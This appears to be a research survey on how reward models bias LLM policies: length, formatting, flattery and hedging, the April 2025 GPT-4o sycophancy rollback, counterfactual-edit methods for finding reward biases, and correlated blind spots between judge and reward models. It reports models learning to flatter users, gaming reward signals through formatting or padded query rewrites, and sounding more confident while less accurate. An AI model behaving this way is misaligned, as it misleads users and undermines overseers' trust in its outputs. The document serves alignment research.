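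The policy wasn't clearly overoptimized. A judge based on GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a stronger reference model 21% of the time, up from 9% for the starting model. Part of that gain may be due to length. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that the answers GPT-4 chose on the same benchmark averaged 325 words, compared with 239 for the ones it rejected.

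Describers readily report large changes in length, as they did for both fine-tuned models in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. But they may call the longer outputs "more thorough" or "padded", which implies a judgment about quality. Counting tokens first measures the change without judging quality.

### Formatting

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a format adds to a score with counterfactual pairs, two versions of a response that differ in only one property. They collected answers that contained a format, such as bold text, removed it, and had each model choose between the two versions. A model with no preference would choose the formatted version about half the time. With 200 pairs per format, chance alone could move that figure by about seven percentage points either way.

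| Model choosing between answers | Bold | List | Emoji | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 85% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 29% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 60% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 31% |

All five favoured bold text, but their preferences on emojis differed sharply. A policy trained against FsfairX would probably use more bold text and fewer emojis, so a single score for "formatting" could hide both changes. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. The retraining weakened its preference for bold text but strengthened its preference for lists.

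People share some of these preferences, though less strongly. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, lists appeared in 39% of winning answers and 32% of losing ones, and bold text appeared in 8% and 5%. Among the answers that GPT-4 judged, bold text appeared in 43% of winning answers and 17% of losing ones.

Formatting can outweigh content. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about the length of a building's shadow, for which GPT-4 ranked a slightly more rigorous answer above a simpler one. When the researchers put parts of the simpler answer in bold without changing its calculation, GPT-4 ranked it first.

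They then traced a bias from the training data to the policy. They removed every answer containing the formats under study from a preference dataset, and the reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which only the better answer had a list, equal to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Adding similar pairs for bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

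Next, they trained policies against a reward model with both biases, starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The policies came to use bold text and lists more often. The effect was stronger when the policy kept writing new answers for the reward model to score, either in reinforcement learning or in repeated rounds of direct preference optimization. After one round on 20,000 pairs, the policy trained with repeated rounds used about as much formatting as one trained in a single pass on 60,000 pairs.

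These policies nearly provide the test that describers need, because the researchers knew which exploits they had planted. But Zhang and colleagues measured the result by searching for patterns and did not ask a describer what had changed. They also don't establish that the policies had passed the point where real quality starts to fall.

A program can settle most questions about formatting by searching a model's raw output for the symbols that mark headings, bullet points and bold text, and counting them. The count is exact if the program handles exceptions such as asterisks in mathematics. The usual mistake is to assume, before counting, whether training added or removed formatting.

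Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes and formatting in essays by the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each version wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words. The base version used 28 headings, list items and other formatting marks in 8,186 words, and the tuned version used five in 9,241. The base version used four em dashes and the tuned version none.

Four em dashes are very little evidence. If both versions used them at the same rate, all four would appear in the base version's essays about 5% of the time. The drop in formatting is larger, from 3.4 marks per 1,000 words in the base version to 0.5 in the tuned version, but one long list can contribute many marks. In another of Freeburg's tests, also with ten essays, the tuned version used 1.9 marks per 1,000 words, about three and a half times as many as in this one. Freeburg attributes the decline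 to RLHF but notes that developers' training differs in many other ways. The comparison covers all of the tuned version's later training, so it cannot isolate the reward's effect.

Freeburg also asked 12 tuned models to write plain prose without formatting. GPT-4.1's formatting marks fell from 6.3 per 1,000 words to zero, but its em dashes fell only from 10.6 to 9.1. This difference is a reason to count the two separately. Human writers vary too much to provide a simple standard for overuse. In eight published essays, em dashes ranged from 0.3 to 17.1 per 1,000 words.

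Describers find shifts in formatting about as easily as shifts in length, and they easily found the added tables in one release of Gemini. A describer can also report the same shift twice, which someone counting hypotheses could mistake for two findings. For the Gemini comparison, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* lists one hypothesis that the preview release used clearer headings and sections, and another that the stable release tended to use continuous narrative.

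Some changes of style have no specific textual feature to search for. Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under nine others. The correlation between reward and this measure averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but was 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A reward model may thus favour writing that resembles one family of models. If a policy drifted that way, a describer might say only that it "sounds like Qwen", and checking that would require repeating the likelihood measurement.

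### Flattery

Praise such as "Great question!" is visible in a single answer, so a describer can notice it and a program can count it. Agreement with the user is harder to find because it depends on what the user said, so a describer that reads only the answers will miss it.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models on questions with known answers, keeping only the questions that a reward model got right without help. They then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt and recorded how often the reward model scored that answer highest.

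| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | almost 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

On questions where it had previously chosen the right answer, even the best of these models rewarded agreement with a wrong suggestion about a quarter of the time. The rate also depended on the subject. AllenAI's model followed wrong suggestions on 76% of mathematics questions but only 27% of questions from PlausibleQA, a general question-answering set. Training a policy on prompts from one subject could therefore make it flatter much more than training it on prompts from another.

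The right-hand column matters because agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, and a measure that counts all agreement would treat a drop in it as an improvement. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in the reward model's activations that best separated agreement from disagreement. On one set of questions, this cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of following wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. But when the model had originally been wrong, it also cut the rate at which a correct suggestion helped from 57% to 17%.

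Opinions have no right answer to check against, so the test needs pairs of prompts that state opposite opinions but are otherwise identical. For example, one user might write, "I think people get more done at home than in an office. Do you agree?" and another might write the same thing with "less" in place of "more". The table gives invented results for a starting model and two possible policies.

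| | Agrees with "more" | Agrees with "less" | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 45% | 5 |
| Policy with a firmer opinion | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Policy that flatters | 90% | 85% | 75 |

Someone who tested only the first prompt would see agreement rise from 60% to 90% for both policies and might call both flattering. Testing the opposite prompt too distinguishes the two, because a model with a steady opinion that always takes a side will agree with one user as often as it disagrees with the other. Its two agreement rates therefore add up to about 100%, and anything above that is agreement that depends on what the user said. A model that often declines to take sides will have a sum below 100%, so one should report its refusals too.

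*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model had a stable preference for books over movies. It agreed 90% of the time with users who said books are better, and disagreed about as often with users who said the reverse. Testing only the first claim would have made this preference look like flattery. On seven other topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, the model agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%. It agreed with false claims about hard facts less than 6% of the time, so a test made up only of such claims would have missed its flattery on matters of taste.

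*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses several other measures. One is whether a model changes its answer after the user pushes back. Another is how often the model agrees with users who have described their background and beliefs. That rate is hard to interpret unless the test includes similar numbers of users from both sides. A third uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The model counts as flattering if it clears a poster whom the community blamed, or clears both sides when the test reverses the roles. The study also scores whether a model validates the user's feelings, accepts a doubtful premise, or avoids giving direct advice.

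A describer can miss flattery on paired opinions even when it sees the prompts. It would note that the policy is more favourable to working from home on the first home-working prompt and that the starting model is more favourable on the second. These notes would split about evenly between the two models, so the 65% rule in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* would discard this evidence of flattery as noise. The describer would have a better chance if it saw both prompts together with each model's answers to them, though none of these studies tried this on an overoptimized policy.

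### How OpenAI missed flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why its checks had not stopped the release. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had already said in its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it relied too much on short-term feedback.

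Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of personality, general usefulness, and skills such as mathematics and coding. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured flattery. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. This test was not an independent check on the new reward, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating. If users give a thumbs-up to flattering answers, both the reward and the test results rise.

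Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI weighed this vague impression against favourable numbers and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The testers were describing how the model differed from the previous version, but their report didn't give a hypothesis that anyone could check. "Agrees with users' plans more often than the previous version" could have been tested with paired prompts. A language model might have written that description, but OpenAI doesn't mention using one for this purpose, so the episode isn't evidence of whether one would have.

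The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It also said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

The episode is the best-documented public case of reward training increasing flattery, but it is limited evidence about describers. The two releases differed in several ways, including their use of fresher data and users' saved memories. OpenAI also published no flattery rates for either version, so outsiders can't tell how large a shift its checks missed.

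### Hedging

Reward models tend to push policies away from expressing doubt. Fein and colleagues compared answers beginning "The answer is" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When a correct answer was hedged in this way, the models chose it over a plain wrong answer less often, by an average of 23 percentage points. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, all five models chose the plain wrong answer over the hedged correct one more than half the time. A sensible reward model would rank the answers in this order: plain correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, plain wrong.

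The preference for plain answers over hedged ones barely depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could, and 98.6% of the time when it could not. In the one exception to the general preference for plain answers, AllenAI's model scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one 63% of the time on PlausibleQA.

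Fein and colleagues tested only one hedging phrase in this experiment, but real answers hedge in many ways. A related test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to an answer. The level each reward model favoured correlated only weakly (0.00 to 0.35) with whether the model could identify the right answer.

A policy trained against such a model would probably hedge less, but another kind of reward can produce a different effect that is also called hedging. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model at TikTok that rewrites search queries, using the last video a person watched as context. Its reward came from a model that judges how relevant a video is to a query. A rewrite earned a high reward if it matched the videos people tended to click on better than the ones they ignored.

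During a pilot, the rewriter learned to add what Wen and colleagues call hedging clauses, which listed several things the user might have meant. An invented example is turning "jaguar" into "jaguar animal, jaguar car price, jaguar football team". These lists raised the reward because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores for shared words and the clicked videos covered more meanings than the ignored ones. The system also cut every rewrite at 30 tokens before scoring it, so exceeding that limit did not lower the reward.

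The reward measures kept improving. Wen and colleagues noticed the problem because average length was rising slowly and the share of rewrites that reached the 30-token limit was rising sharply. They found the cause by inspecting the rewrites. Average length alone would have understated the change because no rewrite could exceed the limit. Anyone comparing lengths should also report how many answers each model failed to finish.

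To fix this, they added a small penalty, which by their formula reduced the reward of a rewrite that hit the limit by about 3%. In a comparison of two versions trained on the same week of data, the penalty reduced the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%, and the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens. Such a large effect from a small change in reward fits the exponential weighting in the ideal policy.

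The rewriter hedged its bets without expressing doubt, so a search for "perhaps" or "I'm not sure" would have missed the clauses. A describer might have reported that the rewrites "hedge more", which could have misled readers into thinking they expressed more uncertainty. When proposing a hypothesis about hedging, a describer should therefore specify whether the answer expresses uncertainty, lists several possibilities or avoids giving advice.

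Counting hedge words does not show whether the policy has become better or worse at expressing doubt. That depends on calibration, which is how well an answer's confidence matches its chance of being right. Suppose a starting model and two policies each answer 100 factual questions.

| | Hedged answers | Correct when hedged | Plain answers | Correct when plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 20 (50%) | 60 | 54 (90%) |
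| Policy that learned more | 10 | 5 (50%) | 90 | 81 (90%) |
| Policy that only sounds surer | 10 | 5 (50%) | 90 | 69 (77%) |

In these invented figures, both policies hedge a quarter as often as the starting model. The first policy's added confidence is justified, because its unhedged answers are still right 90% of the time. The second gets 74 questions right, the same as the starting model, but it gives 21 unhedged wrong answers instead of six. Counting hedge words can't distinguish the two policies, and neither can a describer that doesn't know the right answers.

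Language models can at least measure how much doubt an answer expresses. Fein and colleagues removed the penalty on hedging from their reward models and collected 257 cases where this changed which response scored higher. GPT-5.1 read each response separately and rated its uncertainty from 1 to 10. The newly favoured responses averaged 3.3 and the others 2.4, a difference far too large to be chance. But GPT-5.1 was asked directly about uncertainty, whereas a describer has to mention it without being asked.

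### The four shifts compared

None of these studies ran a describer on a policy known to be overoptimized for any of the four shifts. The fourth column is therefore based on comparisons between other pairs of models and on what a describer would need to detect to find each shift.

| Shift | What reward models favour | Simplest reliable measure | How readily a describer names it | Usual mistake | Evidence from overoptimized policies |
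|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Long answers in an older model; shorter ones in four recent models, on mathematics | Token count, with the share of unfinished answers | Readily, if the change is large | Treating all extra words as padding | Counts only: summaries doubled in length |
| Formatting | Usually bold text and lists; models disagree on emojis | Pattern search, one format at a time | Readily, sometimes twice | Assuming that training always adds it | Counts only: lists rose to about half of answers |
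| Flattery | Agreement with a wrong suggestion, 24% to 63% of the time | Agreement with opposite opinions in paired prompts | Praise readily, agreement probably not | Testing only one side of an opinion | None; the GPT-4o update is the nearest case |
| Hedging | Usually plain answers, even wrong ones | Accuracy of hedged and plain answers, counted separately | Unknown for doubt; cannot judge calibration without the right answers | Treating fewer hedge words as better or worse calibration | None for expressed doubt; the query rewriter listed possible meanings instead |

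## Which of the described differences did the reward model cause?

A policy may flatter or pad its answers more than its starting model does, even if the reward model doesn't give higher scores for flattery or padding. The change may be a side effect of rewarding something else. For example, a reward model that favours long answers may also lead the policy to add headings. Someone repairing the reward model therefore needs to know which properties affect the score, as well as how the outputs changed.

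That takes two measurements. One is the shift, meaning how much more common the property is in the policy's answers. The other is the change in score when someone adds the property to an answer and leaves everything else alone. Together they give four cases:

| | Adding the property raises the score | Adding it does not raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| More common after training | Rewarded change (an exploit or an improvement) | Side effect |
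| Not more common after training | Unused bias | Nothing to explain |

A describer that compares outputs can find only the properties in the top row, and it cannot tell the two kinds apart.

### How an unrewarded property spreads

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for the change in a property's share during one training step. Let s be 1 if an answer has the property and 0 if not, and let ω be the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Then

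change in share = Cov(ω, s)

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait's average across generations. The formula depends only on whether the property occurs in answers that become more likely, regardless of why they do. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, the reward depends only on correctness, and one training step makes each correct answer 1.2 times as likely and each incorrect one 0.8 times as likely. If 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones contain a list, the share of answers with a list rises from 20% to 22%, even though lists themselves are not rewarded.

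In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues kept the reward the same and varied how common a property was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. The property became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. They then trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The formula closely tracked how much wrong suggestions swayed the model over 100 training steps. No reward model was involved, but the formula holds for any reward.

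Two starting models trained against the same reward model can pick up different side effects, because the correlation comes from each model's own answers. A habit can also be rewarded in one setting and be a side effect in another. For example, OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to the reward for its Nerdy personality, but the mentions spread to answers where that reward did not apply.

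### Editing one property at a time

Comparing the average scores of answers with and without a property does not show whether the property itself earns reward. If answers with apologies also tend to be longer, the comparison measures the effect of length too. A better test uses counterfactual pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did for formatting.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use such pairs to define two quantities for a property A:

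R(A) = average of [r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)]

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with A

Here r is the reward model's score, x is a prompt and y is an answer. A tie counts as half a win in J. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for human opinion. Wang and colleagues call a property A a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favours A and the judge dislikes it. A flaw that the judge also likes would not count as a bias.

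A language model made each pair by adding the property to an existing answer. It was instructed to change as little as possible, keep the length, style and tone, and leave any mistakes alone.

### A search that needs no policy

Wang and colleagues looked for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that then ranked first on RewardBench 2. They did not train a policy against it. Instead, they wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories, and had language models generate user prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

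A describer then read several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposed properties that might explain the ranking. The researchers had reversed the scores without telling the describer. They asked it what the low-scoring answers had in common, so it looked for flaws in the answers that the reward model had actually scored highest.

The search started with up to 64 candidates per topic and ran for five rounds. In each round, Wang and colleagues measured R and J on 16 or 32 prompts, kept the candidates with the best combinations of high R and low J, and had a language model write four variations of each for the next round. With the same total number of candidates, this evolutionary search seemed to work better than proposing them all at once, though they ran each version only once.

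During the search, GPT-5-mini rewrote all the answers. For validation on new prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also rewrote answers, because an effect that appears with several rewriters is less likely to be an artifact of one. A candidate needed a p-value below 0.05 for both R and J after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested. After a manual check for duplicates and harmless properties, 17 candidates from seven topics remained.

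The final test used prompts that the search had not used. Both R and J had to pass a stricter cutoff of 0.01, again corrected for the number of candidates. Results from at least two of the three rewriters also had to support the effect. Ten of the 17 candidates passed. The table shows six of the 17, with R(A) for each rewriter.

| Added property | Topic | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | J(A) | Passed? |
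|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Uncited quotation from an official | Made-up events | 1.29 | 1.24 | 1.10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | Yes |
| Suggests a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | 2.80 | 3.20 | 2.46 | 0.17 to 0.26 | Yes |
| Encourages gathering evidence | Conspiracy theories | 1.73 | 2.08 | −0.17 | 0.11 to 0.55 | Yes |
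| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 | No |
| Long bullet points | TikTok ideas | 6.37 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.18 to 0.33 | No |

Three of the seven failures, including "Hope this helps!", passed the test for reward and failed only because the judge did not clearly dislike them. The reward model therefore favoured 13 of the 17 properties. If a policy began ending its answers with "Hope this helps!", the reward model would have rewarded that change, though the change might be harmless.

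### Odd spacing and invented facts

The search found the triple spaces indirectly. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the describer proposed "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". The reward model actually penalized typos, but later variations on that description led to repeated words, then extra spacing, and finally triple spaces.

The effect depends heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised the average score on 13 of the 20 topics, by as much as 2.37 points for conspiracy theories, but lowered it by 2.20 points for Python debugging and 3.68 for workplace emails. Adding a list, a more ordinary formatting change, raised the score by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides but only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts. R(A) should therefore come from the same kinds of prompts as the shift it is meant to explain.

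The uncited quotations came from prompts about events that never happened, which suggested a broader bias toward made-up details. Wang and colleagues wrote a new property by hand to cover any specific, subtly false details about the made-up event. Adding these details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, though the judge preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time (J = 0.156). The bias the search had found was real, but uncited quotations were only a special case of it.

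To estimate what the search might miss, the researchers planted bonuses for three properties (an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists) and checked whether the describer's first round of proposals included the favored property. The describer did best when the property appeared in some of the sampled answers but not nearly all of them. Each point on their graph comes from only ten trials, and eight successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. The describer also succeeded when random noise almost hid the bonus, so it may have been proposing familiar properties regardless of the scores.

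Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn a bias that its reward model has, because the starting model may almost never write text that shows it. None of the sampled answers they checked had triple spaces, so reinforcement learning would have had nothing to strengthen. A trained policy's outputs therefore add evidence about which of the reward model's biases the policy learned, which an audit of the reward model can't supply.

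### When the rewriter changes more than asked

R(A) is only as reliable as the edits used to measure it. On the final test, the 17 candidates gained an average of 2.0 points with GPT-5-mini's rewrites, 1.3 with Claude Haiku 4.5's and 0.8 with Grok 4.1 Fast's. GPT-5-mini may add the properties more forcefully. The search also used only its rewrites, so it would have favoured any candidate that prompted GPT-5-mini to make other improvements. The long bullet points look like such a case, since they gained 6.37 points with GPT-5-mini's rewrites and less than 1 with each of the other models'.

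Ratings of the edits do not establish which differences the reward model caused. GPT-5-mini gave at least 95% of each rewriter's edits a 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only what was necessary, but it was one of the rewriters and so graded its own edits too. Even a small unwanted change can also have a large effect on the reward score.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a property in both directions, by adding it to the lower-scoring of two answers and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In one example, a user asked why waves are always on land, and the property was inviting the user to say which type of wave they meant. Adding the invitation raised the score by 2.5 points, but the rewriter had replaced an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon with it. Removing the invitation from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.3 points. The property passed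 in both directions, but much of the 2.5-point gain probably came from deleting the irrelevant question.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for unwanted changes by rewriting each text twice. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, then measured whether starting with a vowel affected a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, gives the correct difference of zero.

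The correction assumes that the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, and that those changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the property is present. The first assumption could easily fail for length, because a rewriter may repeat itself when asked for a longer answer but will not when asked for a shorter one.

Using this method, Reber and colleagues found that several leading reward models favoured length much less than simple averages had suggested. This fits the weak correlation between length and reward that Fein and colleagues found when they compared answers to the same prompt.

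A second safeguard is a placebo edit, which rewords the text without changing its meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure was not evidence that the model was sensitive to gender. With the same method, Yang and colleagues still found gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

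They edited prompts, not answers for a reward model to score, but the idea also applies to answers. The same rewriter could make an edit of about the same size that leaves the property out, and one would subtract that edit's average reward gain from R(A). Averaging already removes most random changes in reward from R(A), but not the effect of a rewriter that tends to tidy the text. Wang and colleagues used no such placebo. Their result for triple spaces needs it least, because that edit changes no words.

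### Biases that travel together

Even when an edit is clean, the description it tests may be wrong. He and colleagues trained a language model to read two answers with different scores and name the behaviours that explain the gap, using properties that had passed in both directions as examples of good explanations. On 300 new pairs of answers, between 38% and 48% of the trained model's explanations passed both ways, depending on the reward model and the explainer. For GPT-4o without this training, the figure was 35% to 38%. Most explanations therefore failed, although some may have failed because the edits were poor.

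One reason is that many properties overlap. From 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six possible biases:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's details
- mentioning related uses
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

They illustrate each one by rewriting the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy." Five of the six rewrites are longer than the original. If a reward model favoured only length, a policy trained against it might seem to have picked up all five habits. To separate the effect of a habit from that of length, one can compare edits that add the same number of words but differ in whether they show the habit.

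Overlap also complicates repairs. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the same Skywork model that Wang and colleagues studied. They subtracted a length penalty of 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward in some runs and used no penalty in others, with four runs of each kind. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the trained model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.

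The penalized policy sounds more confident than its starting model and makes more factual errors. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes. A describer who compared only the penalized policy with its starting model could easily attribute them to the reward model instead. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging because hedging takes extra words. Training two sets of policies on rewards that differ in one respect is the most direct way to find what caused a shift, but it also takes the most compute.

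The policies trained without a penalty may also have failed to pick up one of the reward model's biases. Fein and colleagues found that reward models, including Skywork's, usually favour plain answers over hedged ones, yet these policies did not become more confident.

Length can also be tied to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A reward for brevity could therefore increase sycophancy as a side effect, although their length penalty produced no significant change in it.

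They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a repair removed a bias or moved the problem elsewhere, because the outcome also depends on the starting model. Finding out requires examining the outputs of a policy trained after the repair. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but acknowledge that a bias could move to a property nobody is tracking. A describer doesn't need a list of properties in advance, so it could help by comparing policies trained before and after the repair.

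### One difference followed to a verdict

As an invented example, suppose a describer reports that a policy ends more of its answers with a one-sentence summary, and held-out outputs confirm that the share rose from 10% to 45% in training with β = 1.

A researcher first compares the reward model's scores for the starting model's answers. Answers with a summary score 1.9 points higher on average than those without one. By the formula for the ideal policy, a bonus of that size would raise the share of answers with a summary from 10% to about 42%, so a reward for summaries seems to explain almost the whole shift.

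She then has a language model add a summary to several hundred answers that lack one, and the average score rises by 0.5 points. But the score stays up when the language model removes the summaries again, and a paraphrase of similar size with no summary also gains 0.5 points. The language model's tidying therefore accounts for the whole gain, and she estimates the effect of the summary itself at zero, give or take 0.2 points.

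At β = 1, even a bonus of 0.2 would raise the share only from 10% to 12%, so she can rule out a direct reward as the main cause. At β = 0.1, which means much heavier training, the same bonus could explain the entire rise to 45%, and she would need many more edits to rule out a direct reward.

She notices that most of the answers with summaries set out numbered steps. The starting model uses steps in 10% of its answers, and it ends 80% of those with a summary, compared with 2% of the rest. Adding steps raises the score by 2.4 points after the same corrections. At β = 1, that bonus would increase the share of answers with steps from 10% to 55%. If summaries stayed as common as before both in answers with steps and in those without, 45% of all answers would end with one, which matches the observed share.

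She concludes that the reward model favours numbered steps and that the summaries are a side effect. Penalizing summaries would leave the preference for steps in place. To test this, she could remove the bonus for steps from the reward and train a new policy. If she is right, the share of its answers with summaries should stay close to 10%.

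## Do the describer and the reward model miss the same things?

The study of the one-sentence summaries used language models to describe the shift and edit the answers. Developers train such language models and reward models on similar text and tune them to similar preferences. If both favour padded answers, the describer may overlook padding for the same reason the reward model rewarded it.

Suppose a policy has learned to pad its answers with advice nobody asked for. The describer may omit this change, or it may call the answers "more thorough", so that a developer reads the fault as an improvement. Even if the describer reports the padding correctly, the judge may reject the description because it rates the extra advice as relevant. A judge can also confirm a false description.

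There is little direct evidence from tools that describe differences. VibeCheck missed two faults that its developers suspected were common to GPT models, and a Claude judge accepted a single git-history exploit as routine. Most of the research concerns how language models answer questions or choose between two answers, so it is mainly relevant to the judge.

### A filter that removes shared faults

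In their search for reward model biases, Wang and colleagues kept only properties that the judge disliked. Suppose that making answers vaguer raises the reward model's score by 1.5 points, and that the judge prefers the vaguer version in 70% of pairs. The search would discard vagueness, just as it would discard a real improvement. People check only the properties that pass this filter, so they would never see vagueness.

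Wang and colleagues expected the choice of judge to matter little, provided it was capable and broadly shared human values, because the biases they found were plainly undesirable. But those biases had passed the filter, so they aren't evidence of what it removed. The test with planted bonuses doesn't provide that evidence either, because the researchers used one reward model in both roles. They raised its score for the planted property in one role and lowered it in the other, so the two sets of scores were bound to differ.

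In practice, the describer and the reward model often miss the same things. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They showed 100 pairs of each kind to people, four reward models and three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Both groups of models favoured vague answers far more than people did. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in more than half of the vagueness pairs.

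People chose flattering answers about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose them about as often, but the judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time. With such a judge, flattery would never count as a bias under Wang and colleagues' definition, however strongly a reward model favoured it. These judges are now old, and GPT-4o had also written the answers, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

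One inexpensive repair is to have a person read a sample of the discarded candidates, starting with those that raise the reward score most.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

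A judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark free-text answers to questions with known solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, a model got better marks if its mistakes resembled the judge's own, even after the researchers controlled for its accuracy. They also compared 130 models, and the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say that establishing a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

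Two studies from 2026 measured the effect on panels of judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on how two sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, and with independent errors that figure would have been about 0.02%. On pairs of chatbot answers, the nine votes were worth 2.0.

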